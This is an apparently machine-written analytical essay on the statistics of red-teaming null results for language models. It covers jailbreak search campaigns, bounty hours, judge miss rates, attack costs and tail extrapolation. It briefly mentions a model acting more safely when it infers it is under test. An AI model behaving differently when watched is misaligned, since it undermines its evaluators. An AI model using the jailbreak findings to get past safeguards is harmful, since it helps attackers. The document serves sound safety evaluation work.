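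Controls can also be unrealistic because the testers know that there is something to find. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with implanted behaviours, but in one of its prompts it tells the auditing agent that a behaviour has been implanted. A red team working on a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may give up sooner.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, has run a test that resembles a positive control for Claude Fable 5. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on several models. They assembled 1,000 at random from a stock of components, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity.

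| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show that the procedure can find universal jailbreaks, which makes the null results for the last two models much more informative. Those results are good evidence that Fable 5 lacks the kind of weakness that Grok 4.5 has. The table does not show that q1 is close to 1, because a model whose flaw the procedure missed would have appeared in it as robust. A true control needs other evidence that the flaw is there.

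Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses, because of their cost. They note that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The q1 of their procedure may therefore be high for weakly defended systems and low for well-defended ones. The 1,500 candidates are also not 1,500 independent trials, because they share 67 components. When estimating costs, the team discounts successful jailbreaks that are near-duplicates.

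The target may also behave differently from the control. Kaur points out that if a model acts more safely when it infers that it is under test, a q1 measured on a control that does not do this will be too high. A related problem may already affect public benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on harmful requests, first plainly worded and then disguised by known jailbreaks. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the requests, or given answers that the scoring system could not decode. The benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations. A model that has learned to refuse familiar jailbreaks could pass a test made of them and still be vulnerable to a new one.

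The best control would therefore be as close to the target as possible. A developer could give testers several versions of the same system, one of which has a known weakness or a safeguard switched off, without saying which is which. That would measure q1 for one flaw under realistic conditions. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a system that is known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q0, which can only understate the evidence in a null result, whereas setting q0 to zero without justification would overstate it.

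### Errors of scoring

A campaign's q1 is the chance of reaching a severe failure multiplied by the chance of recognising it once reached. A team that reaches a severe failure 75% of the time and recognises 80% of the failures it reaches has a q1 of 60%.

The likelihood (1 − dθ)ⁿ depends on d and θ only through their product, so the assessor can calculate the limit on θ as if detection were perfect and then divide it by d. With d = 0.8, the limit from 6,500 clean trials rises from 4.6 to 5.8 in 10,000, and with d = 0.1 it would be 46 in 10,000.

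Large campaigns usually rely on automated judges, programs that classify each response as harmful or not. Several groups have compared these judges with human labels. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses, 48 of which a human had labelled as successful attacks. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of labelled responses, one with 73 successes among 330. The table also includes the judges used by Timm and colleagues and by Maple and colleagues. The last column applies each miss rate to 6,500 independent clean trials.

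| Judge | Source of the human labels | Share of successes missed | 95% limit on θ, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Wan and colleagues | 6% | 4.9 |
| JADES | Mu | 8% | 5.0 |
| Search for refusal phrases | Wan and colleagues | 15% | 5.4 |
| MLCommons ensemble | Maple and colleagues | 16% | 5.5 |
| FAR.AI's three evaluators | Timm and colleagues | 24% | 6.0 |
| JailbreakBench | Mu | 25% | 6.1 |
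| HarmBench classifier | Wan and colleagues | 44% | 8.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Wan and colleagues | 73% | 17 |

Most of these corrections are small compared with the effect of dependent trials or of a search that never reaches the flaw. But the miss rates come from successful attacks of all kinds, and the rate for severe failures could be quite different. FAR.AI's evaluators missed 33% of true jailbreaks in biology and 11% in cybersecurity.

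A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to d. On the 330 responses, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate but missed a quarter of the successes. A judge that labeled every response harmless would have been 78% accurate. If severe failures occurred once in 1,000 trials, that same judge would be 99.9% accurate, and every campaign that relied on it would find no severe failure.

Misses matter more when a finding requires many successes. Suppose FAR.AI's evaluators missed 24% of every technique's successes. A technique that worked on 75% of requests, the threshold for counting as universal, would then appear to work on only about 57%. It would have to work on about 98% to qualify. At the miss rate for biology, even a technique that worked every time would appear to work only 67% of the time. The team found ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3, so the misses cannot be spread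 so evenly across techniques. Still, a null result in biology deserves less weight than one in cybersecurity.

The 24% may also be too low. For the two models with many jailbreaks, the team labelled a sample split roughly evenly between responses the evaluators had flagged and responses they had not. Of the unflagged responses, 28% were jailbreaks. If unflagged responses made up more than half of the full test, the evaluators' miss rate was higher there than in the sample.

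### Disagreement about what counts as success

A judge's miss rate on one system may not hold for another. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge's verdict from the verdict of an "oracle", an ideal expert who applies the intended definition of success. If the true success rate is α, the rate that the judge reports will on average be:

reported rate = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α))

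In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of errors on the two systems.

The MLCommons results show that error rates measured on one set of responses may not hold on another. On human-labelled responses, the ensemble passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, it would report at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, even for models that never failed. It reported only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without an attack. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower in the benchmark than on the labelled set, and its miss rate may have been different too.

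A judge's miss rate is especially hard to measure after a null result, because the model has no known failures to test the judge on. FAR.AI's staff labelled 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and found no jailbreaks. They initially found five among 100 responses from GPT-5.5, all of which the evaluators had missed. In a second, blind review, they decided that none of the five was a jailbreak, which changed the measured miss rate for GPT-5.5 from 100% to undefined.

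That second review covered only the 84 cases in which the evaluators and the first human label disagreed, and it changed 18 labels, all to match the evaluators' verdict. The reviewers did not recheck cases where the two had agreed, some of which may also have been wrong, so the procedure could only improve the evaluators' apparent accuracy.

Human labels also have problems. Nine reviewers for MLCommons agreed well on whether 40 responses were unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88, but a single person labelled the remaining 819. In Wan and colleagues' study, one author did all the labelling.

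Some disagreements are about definitions. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. On the 1,040 responses, the human labels gave success rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for two models, whereas the eight judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the 48 successes, but 23 of those were misinformation, for which it has no category. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one judge scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. An assessor looking for severe failures always sets the cutoff near the top of the scale, where a small change can reduce a handful of findings to none.

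Adding judges reduces false alarms but does not necessarily reduce misses. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave five AI judges the same 6,840 attempts that an initial scorer had flagged as successful. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% and the most lenient 66.5%. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate was 9.91% if one judge's vote was enough and 4.11% if all five had to agree. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 10.39% to 1.37%, so Opus looked worse under the first rule and Fable looked worse under the second. These figures count harmful answers of any severity, so they do not contradict Anthropic's statement about critical jailbreaks.

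The five judges never saw the attempts that the first scorer had marked harmless. As Franco notes, their review could remove false alarms but not recover missed successes. Anthropic's review of the 11 candidate breaks in Fable 5.1 had the same limitation: it could reduce the number of severe findings, but only re-examining the other sessions could have increased it.

Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by one language model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. If the correlation between ratings is ρ, no number of them can give more information than 1/ρ independent ratings. A developer would learn more about d by having relevant experts check a random sample of the responses that the judge labeled harmless.

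### Two examples of a missed flaw

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has a severe flaw, and that a campaign would find it 60% of the time. If the campaign finds nothing, the same calculation as for the 100 models gives:

P(flaw | null result) = (0.90 × 0.40) / (0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10) ≈ 0.78

The campaign was reasonably good, but the flaw is still much more likely than not to exist. It would take six independent campaigns of this quality, all finding no severe failure, to bring the probability below 5%.

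The second example drops the assumption that repeated campaigns are independent. An assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a flaw exists and, whether or not it does, a 10% chance that the testing method cannot detect this kind of flaw. If the flaw exists and the method can detect it, each campaign has a 60% chance of finding it.

| Clean campaigns | Probability of the flaw if the method can certainly see it | Probability with a 10% chance that it cannot |
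|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 15% | 16% |
| 2 | 6% | 9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 4.1% |

The first campaign is worth nearly as much in either column. After that the columns separate, and the last one never falls below about 4%. Out of 1,000 such cases, 300 have the flaw, and in 30 of those the method cannot see it. Endless testing would expose the other 270 and leave 730 clean records, 30 of them from flawed systems:

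lowest possible probability = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70) ≈ 0.04

Kaur's formula has no such floor if the assessor treats repeated campaigns as independent. Five clean campaigns with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1 would give 15.85 bits, dividing the odds by about 59,000. With the 10% blind spot, no number of campaigns can give more than 3.3 bits, or divide the odds by more than ten. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's probability that the method is blind would also rise from 10% towards about 14%, because a blind method always gives clean results.

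More of the same testing cannot lower the 4% floor, but evidence about the method can. If positive controls with similar flaws reduced the chance of blindness from 10% to 2%, the floor would fall to about 0.8%. Adding a second method with its own independent 10% chance of blindness would instead lower the floor from 4% to about 0.4%. If the second method is blind to exactly the same flaws as the first, the floor stays at 4%.

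## Treat hours of search as a waiting time that was cut short

Developers often report red-teaming effort in hours, such as the 74 hours Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1. Even when a whole campaign counts as only one trial, its length helps an assessor estimate q1.

Let W be the number of hours a team would need to find a universal jailbreak if it kept going. A team that stops after T hours without finding one has shown only that W is greater than T. The waiting time is therefore right-censored, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a study ends.

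### The exponential model

The simplest model assumes that a team finds universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. Statisticians call this rate the hazard. If T hours are divided into m short slices, the chance of a find in each slice is about λT/m, and the chance that all m slices are empty is (1 − λT/m)^m. As the slices get shorter, this approaches:

P(no find in T hours) = e^(−λT)

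This is the likelihood of the null result. The average time to find is 1/λ, and the campaign's q1 is 1 − e^(−λT).

Setting the likelihood equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on λ of about 3/T, which is the rule of three with hours in place of trials. The corresponding lower limit on the average time to find a severe failure is about T/3, which is about 25 hours for a 74-hour campaign and about 334 hours for a 1,000-hour campaign. If a system would take this team 25 hours to break on average, there is a 5% chance that the team finds no severe failure in 74 hours.

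These limits apply to the average search time, so a particular search may be much shorter. If the average is 334 hours, the chance of finding a severe failure within the first 100 hours is 26%.

The same formula shows how long a campaign has to be. A developer who wants to claim an average of at least 500 hours per find needs about 1,500 hours without one. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". If that means an average of at least 72 hours of expert work per find, supporting the claim would take about 216 expert hours without one.

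A Bayesian assessor can also forecast further searches. With a flat prior on λ, the posterior density after T clean hours is Te^(−λT). Averaging the chance of another H clean hours over this posterior gives:

P(no find in the next H hours) = ∫ Te^(−λT) × e^(−λH) dλ = T/(T + H)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance that another 1,000 are clean is 50%, and the chance that another 100,000 are clean is about 1%. Users of a popular product could easily spend 100,000 hours trying to jailbreak it. Anthropic has described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users spent ten hours on jailbreak attempts, they would spend 100,000 hours in total.

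The flat prior is pessimistic because it treats rates of zero to one and one to two finds per hour as equally likely. Jeffreys' prior for a rate is proportional to 1/√λ and replaces T/(T + H) with its square root, which raises the 1% to 10%. The 95% limit on λ changes much less, from 3.0/T to 1.9/T.

### When the rate is not constant

The assumption of a constant hazard is probably wrong in two ways. It implies that the 900th hour of an unsuccessful search is as likely to turn up a severe failure as the first, and that 100 people working ten hours each are as likely to find one as a single person working 1,000.

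If the hazard varies over time, the likelihood of a null result is e^(−Λ), where Λ is the hazard summed over the hours of search. A null result limits Λ to about 3 with 95% confidence, but it doesn't show whether the hazard was rising or falling. An assessor needs other evidence of the trend before forecasting.

The hazard falls over time if testers try the easy routes first. A Weibull model can represent this by setting Λ to (T/s)^k, where s is a time scale and the hazard falls when k is below 1. With a flat prior on the multiplier of T^k, the forecast becomes (T/(T + H))^k. If k is 0.5, the chance of finding no severe failure in 100,000 more hours is 10%, compared with 1% under a constant hazard.

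Differences in skill also make the hazard appear to fall. Suppose half of all testers would find a universal jailbreak in 10 hours on average and the other half would take 1,000. At the start, the average hazard is about 5% per hour. Among testers still searching after 50 hours, it is about 0.17%, although no individual's rate has changed. Nearly all of the skilled testers have succeeded by then, so a tester who has found nothing is very probably one of the slow ones, and the long search is partly evidence of that tester's lower skill.

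The hazard can also rise, because some jailbreaks require a long stretch of continuous work. Before Fable 5's launch, Trajectory Labs needed five days just to adapt one existing technique to the final safeguards. If a universal jailbreak takes at least 40 hours of work by the same person, 100 people who each give up after ten hours cannot find it, so their 1,000 hours without success are no evidence against it. A developer should therefore report both the total hours and how they were divided among testers.

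Later attackers may also work faster than the testers because they have more skill or better tools. If they work r times as fast, the forecast is T/(T + rH). The experiment by Timm and colleagues gives some idea of how large r can be. The expert's candidates were 12 times as likely as the random ones to be universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Finally, there may be nothing to find. The formula for patients who may be cured covers this case, with the cure fraction p₀ as the probability that the system has no universal jailbreak:

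P(no find in T hours) = p₀ + (1 − p₀)e^(−λT)

Suppose an assessor starts with a p₀ of 10%, and so a 90% probability that a universal jailbreak exists. If a jailbreak would take 500 hours to find on average, 1,000 hours of searching without finding one lower that probability to 55%. If it would take 10,000 hours on average, the same search lowers the probability only to 89%.

The table shows how these assumptions change the forecast after 1,000 clean hours. All rows use a flat prior, and the last one assumes that, after the campaign, the assessor gives a 20% probability that there is nothing to find.

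| Assumption | Next 1,000 hours clean | Next 10,000 clean | Next 100,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Falling hazard (k = 0.5) | 71% | 30% | 10% |
| Later attackers ten times as fast | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% chance of nothing to find | 60% | 27% | 21% |

The last row never falls below 20%, so over a long enough period the cure fraction matters more than anything else in the model. Developers have given little reason to assume it is large. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

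### The 1,000 hours behind Claude Fable 5

When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Taken at face value, this implies that finding one takes at least about 334 hours on average.

According to the system card, the public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic believed to represent around 1,000 hours of effort, or 36 seconds per attempt. The target was Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. Participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it. An attacker without those restrictions would probably work faster, which means an r above 1.

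A private bounty did test Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic does not give the hours spent, but if submissions took as long as attempts in the public bounty, the total was only about 20 hours. The lower limit on the average time to a successful submission would then be about 7 hours instead of 334.

Expert testers at UK AISI made faster progress. Within a few hours, they developed a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive cyber tasks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but not to complete long tasks reliably. UK AISI described these results as interim and warned against using the time taken as a measure of relative robustness, because it had needed to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

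An assessor could combine the teams by weighting their hours. If bounty participants worked a tenth as fast as experts, their 1,000 hours would count as 100 expert hours, and the lower limit on an expert's average time to find a severe failure would be about 33 hours. Nobody has published such weights, but a rough guess is better than treating all hours as equal.

### Claims of a jailbreak after the launch

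The first public claim came within days. SecurityWeek reports that a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information that was already public. It also distinguished the model's own refusals, which users can often talk their way around, from the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. Anthropic defines a true jailbreak as one that gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with a high-risk activity.

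The export control directive of 12 June, which followed the Amazon researchers' report of a bypass, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Fortune (2026), the company believed the bypass would unlock the model's cybersecurity capabilities in only one specific instance.

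Anthropic did not dispute that the technique worked, but disagreed about its importance. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the one exploit in the report. It concluded that the technique had worked only on requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution. Techzine reports that the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who says she is the only outside expert to have read the report, believes there was no jailbreak.

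The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic said at the time that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 system card that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.

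Whether the original null result survived these events depends on what the testers were supposed to be looking for.

| Event | First known occurrence |
|---|---|
| An answer to a single offensive cyber question | UK AISI, within a few hours of getting access |
| A jailbreak for one specific task | Two in the public bounty by 5 June, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| A public claim of a jailbreak | Within days of the launch on 9 June |
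| A bypass that led the government to act | Amazon's report, by 12 June |
| A universal jailbreak | None known on 30 June |
| A critical jailbreak | None known on 1 September |

The waiting time ranges from a few hours to an unknown number above 1,000, depending on the row. Anthropic had claimed only that there was no universal jailbreak, and on the public evidence that was still correct at the end of June. Reading the claim to mean that nobody could get past the safeguards would have been wrong even before the launch.

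The public bounty gives only an upper limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks, but the two task-specific jailbreaks it found allow an imprecise estimate of the rate for that kind. Two finds in 1,000 hours have a likelihood proportional to λ²e^(−1000λ), which peaks at one find per 500 hours. The 95% interval runs from one per 138 hours to one per 4,100.

Anthropic's account of the narrow jailbreaks is open to question. In its 30 June post, Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as minor, meaning that they reached only the safety margin or sometimes ambiguous requests. Yet UK AISI had reported several steps of malicious activity before the launch. UK AISI's testers may have obtained only what other models could also provide, but neither organisation has published enough detail for outsiders to check.

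The 30 June statement is also a weaker test of the forecast than it may seem, because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days before Anthropic disabled it, although expert testing continued. The September statement covers two more months of public use, but it does not simply extend the earlier record because it concerns critical jailbreaks. It would still be true if someone had found a universal jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new.

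Both statements also describe only what Anthropic knew. AI Frontiers argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, so some finders may keep quiet. Criminals have an obvious reason to do so. If only half the finders come forward, the upper limit on λ doubles, as it would with a detection probability of 0.5. Anthropic opened a new reporting programme for Fable 5 when it restored access, which should make reporting easier.

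### The constitutional-classifier bounty

An earlier Anthropic campaign is a better test of the forecast because a large public search came soon after the null result. Constitutional classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic post from February 2025, reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got answers to all ten of a set of forbidden questions.

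Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public from 3 to 10 February, with eight questions to get through. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

With a flat prior and a constant hazard, 3,000 clean hours give a 45% chance that the next 3,700 will also be clean, so a find in that time was slightly more likely than not. The result also fit the limit reasonably well, since the limit from 3,000 clean hours is an average of at least 1,000 hours per find, and the public took 3,700 hours to produce one.

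One case cannot validate the model, and the two systems were different. Anthropic had revised the classifiers because the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, and those changes may have made the revised version easier to break. The demonstration's success rate also depends on what counts as a success. It was one per 925 hours if we count every participant who got through all the questions, and one per 3,700 hours if we count only the universal jailbreak.

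Anthropic kept using constitutional classifiers after the public had beaten them. Timm and colleagues note that the company deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and attribute the strength of the best current safeguards to more than a year of improvements since then.

### UK AISI's times to a jailbreak

UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, so its times are exact observations rather than lower limits. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. This is the roughly 40-fold improvement that UK AISI describes in its trends report. The time also varied by subject, from about 10 minutes for some harmful content to 5 hours for biological misuse.

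These times can help an assessor choose a prior. An assessor who expected UK AISI to need 7 hours on average to break a new model would give that model about a 1 in 40,000 chance of lasting 74 hours against the same team. If another team reports 74 hours without breaking the model, the model is probably much harder to break than the earlier one, the other team is much slower than UK AISI, or both. The assessor can't tell which from the 74 hours alone, but could if both teams also tested the earlier model.

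Newer models do not always take longer to jailbreak. CybersecAsia reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours in 2026. Davies finds that capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and he attributes improvements in resistance to investment in safeguards. An assessor should therefore base the prior on systems with similar safeguards, even if their capabilities differ.

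### FAR.AI's attack costs

A search can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its July results, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for the weakest of four models and more than $14,000 for the two strongest. The technical report by Timm and colleagues estimates both the team's average spending per universal jailbreak found by random search and the expected cost to an attacker who tests candidates one at a time, discards the weak ones after a few attempts and stops at the first success.

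| Model | Average spending per find | Expected cost of a first find, by domain | Expected cost in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 to $206 | More than $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 to $581 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | No finds | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No finds | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

The third column covers the four domains other than biology. The expected cost is higher than the average spending partly because it allows for near-duplicates, counting ten versions of one idea as a single independent jailbreak.

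An attacker who skips the quick screening and tests every candidate in full would spend about 5 to 11 times as much in the domains where the team found universal jailbreaks. The absolute costs also assume access to FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

The entries listed as more than $14,200 are right-censored. Where the team found no universal jailbreak, it used 3 as the number of finds in its cost formula, following the rule of three. A search that cost about $42,500 and found nothing would give the same limit. All 12 combinations of model and domain without a find have this limit, so it reflects the size of the test and cannot be used to rank those models against each other. One of the 12 is Grok 4.5 in biology, although that model was cheap to break in the other four domains.

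Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak if one exists. This overstates the result, because $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost. If the average were $14,200, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding for less than that and a 7% chance of succeeding within the first $1,000.

The limit also applies only to fixed attacks. The team found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, which UK AISI reportedly jailbroke within hours. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

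In a second comparison, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 during FAR.AI's test. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could adapt and start again after a block, completed 57% of a set of short cyber tasks on Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards and 5% on Fable 5. Many of these tasks were simple, and the attacker worked on each one separately, so a high score is not the same as a universal jailbreak. Even so, the two models had the same null result in FAR.AI's test, although Opus 4.8 was far easier for an adaptive attacker to misuse.

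## Use the milder failures to estimate the severe ones

Two systems with the same null result can differ greatly in their milder failures, as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 did. Reporting only that nothing reached the threshold c leaves this difference out. If one campaign's worst finding scored 2 out of 10 and another campaign had twenty findings just under c, both could report a null result, but most people would worry more about the second system.

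They would be right to worry if severe failures are more extreme versions of mild ones, but mild failures are a poor guide if severe ones arise in some other way. The exponential curve for severity in the five-score example relies on the first assumption, but was chosen for no particular reason. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for rare extremes such as floods, gives a better reason for choosing a curve, but it does not determine one crucial number.

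### The generalised Pareto tail

Engineers who need to know the height of a once-in-100-years flood often have less than 100 years of records. They fit a curve to the highest floods on record and extend it. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), a paper on evaluating search systems, explains the theorem behind this practice, which carries the names of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For nearly every continuous distribution, the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, and the approximation improves as u rises. The probability of a score above c is then:

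P(S > c) = ζ(1 + ξ(c − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

- S and c are the severity of a trial's outcome and the severity threshold, as before.
- u is a lower threshold, high enough for the theorem to apply but low enough for the campaign to have found failures above it.
- ζ (zeta) is the probability that a trial scores above u.
- σ (sigma) is the scale, which describes how far above u the scores typically spread.
- ξ (xi) is the shape. If it is negative, severity has a maximum. If it is zero, the formula becomes ζe^(−(c − u)/σ), the exponential curve of the earlier example. If it is positive, the tail is heavy, so very severe failures are much less rare than an exponential curve would suggest.

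Suppose 2% of trials score above u, the scale is 0.5, and c lies 2 points above u. The table shows what three shapes imply for a campaign of 1,000 independent trials.

| Shape ξ | P(S > c) | Expected scores above u | Expected scores above u + 1 | Expected severe failures | Chance of a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 20 | 1.3 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.0004 | 20 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 69% |
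| 0.3 | 0.0014 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 24% |

The first shape has a maximum score of exactly c, so it predicts no severe failures. The second predicts about 370 in the next million trials, and the third about 1,440. Yet all three predict 20 scores above u, and their predicted counts above u + 1 differ by only about three. A campaign of this size could easily produce the same record under any of them.

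The gap also widens as c moves further above u. If c were 4 points above u instead of 2, the heavy tail would make a severe failure about 50 times as likely as the exponential tail would, up from 4 times.

Scores below c therefore cannot determine the rate above c without an assumption about the shape. With such an assumption, they help a little. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean trials give an upper limit of 0.30% on θ. An assessor who accepts the values of ζ and σ, and is sure that ξ is at most 0.3, can lower that limit to 0.14%, but the improvement depends entirely on being right about ξ.

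### How many mild failures it takes

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of an estimate of ξ as roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above u. With 20 such scores and a true ξ of zero, the 95% interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.44, which includes every value of ξ in the table. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 380 scores above u, or 19,000 trials in this example.

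Zhou shows how misleading a smaller sample can be. The experiment scored the toxicity of language models' replies to test whether adding noise to a model's input changed the shape of the tail. With 2,000 prompts, which gave 100 scores above the threshold, the shape parameter ξ appeared to rise from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test had not rejected the curve fitted to the smaller sample.

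The estimate of ξ also depends on the threshold u. For one model, Zhou's estimate was 1.21 with u set at the top 5% of scores and −1.01 with u at the top 1%. The toxicity scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and many of the highest were clustered near 1. *Web Scale on a Budget* points out that a score with a maximum cannot have a positive ξ, so the estimate of 1.21 could not be correct. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no maximum, the estimates for all four models fell between −0.18 and 0.

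Evaluators can check the curve by hiding the highest scores, fitting it to the rest and seeing whether it predicts the hidden ones. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) formalizes this check as a betting game for forecasts of extreme rainfall. Evaluators can discard a curve that fails, but a pass supports the curve only up to the highest score on record, which is still below c after a null result.

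### Severity levels without distances

The formula requires the distance from u to c in the same units as σ. The levels of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale have an order but no published distances between them, so an assessor who knows only the levels cannot use the formula.

Suppose 2% of trials are Low or worse and 0.4% are Medium or worse, so failures are five times rarer one step up the scale. If the tail is exponential and the next two steps are as wide as the first, Critical failures have a rate of 1.6 in 10,000. If each of those two steps is twice as wide, the rate is 25 times lower. The assessor can't determine from the counts which widths are right.

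Even if we assigned distances between the severity levels, we would still have to choose a scale. Suppose each level is four times as serious as the one below and a tenth as common. The tail is exponential (ξ = 0) when severity is measured in levels, but heavy (ξ = log 4/log 10, or about 0.6) when it is measured in harm. A claim that a model's failures are "light-tailed" therefore means little unless the scale is given.

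A developer could fix much of this by publishing the underlying scores and the number of trials behind them. Without that information, readers cannot extrapolate even roughly from the 11 candidate breaks in Fable 5.1.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Research on language models mostly measures how close each input comes to causing a failure, instead of using severity scores. This is possible because a model's output is partly random, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Let p(x) be the probability that a single response to input x is harmful. If "harmful" means severely harmful, the severe-failure rate θ is the average of p(x) over the inputs that people send.

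A θ of one in a million could mean that one input in a million always causes a failure, or that every input causes one once in a million responses. Suppose testers collect 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 inputs, for a million responses in all. They have a 63% chance of seeing a failure if every input occasionally fails, but only a 0.1% chance if one input in a million always does. The rare input is more useful to an attacker, because it works every time once somebody has found it.

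Repeated attempts can make a rare output likely. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a Beta distribution to the values of p(x) using data from a few attempts, then predicts success after many. In one of its simulations, which uses a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, a single attempt succeeds on 9% of harmful requests, but 1,000 attempts at each request succeed at least once on about 89% of them. The prediction depends on the fitted curve near p = 0, where a few attempts give little information, and the paper warns that the fit may change if the mix of requests does.

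### Forecasts from the riskiest inputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test set to estimate how high p(x), which it calls the elicitation probability, will rise among the far more numerous inputs a model meets in deployment. The paper therefore mainly concerns rare inputs, although it measures each input by the chance that a randomly sampled output is a failure. This probability can be informative even when every response in the test was harmless, because an input with a p(x) of 1 in 1,000 is more likely to cause a failure than one with a p(x) of 1 in a billion.

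The method works as follows:

1. Measure p(x) for every input in the test set.
2. Convert each value to a score, −log(−log p(x)), which spreads out the small probabilities.
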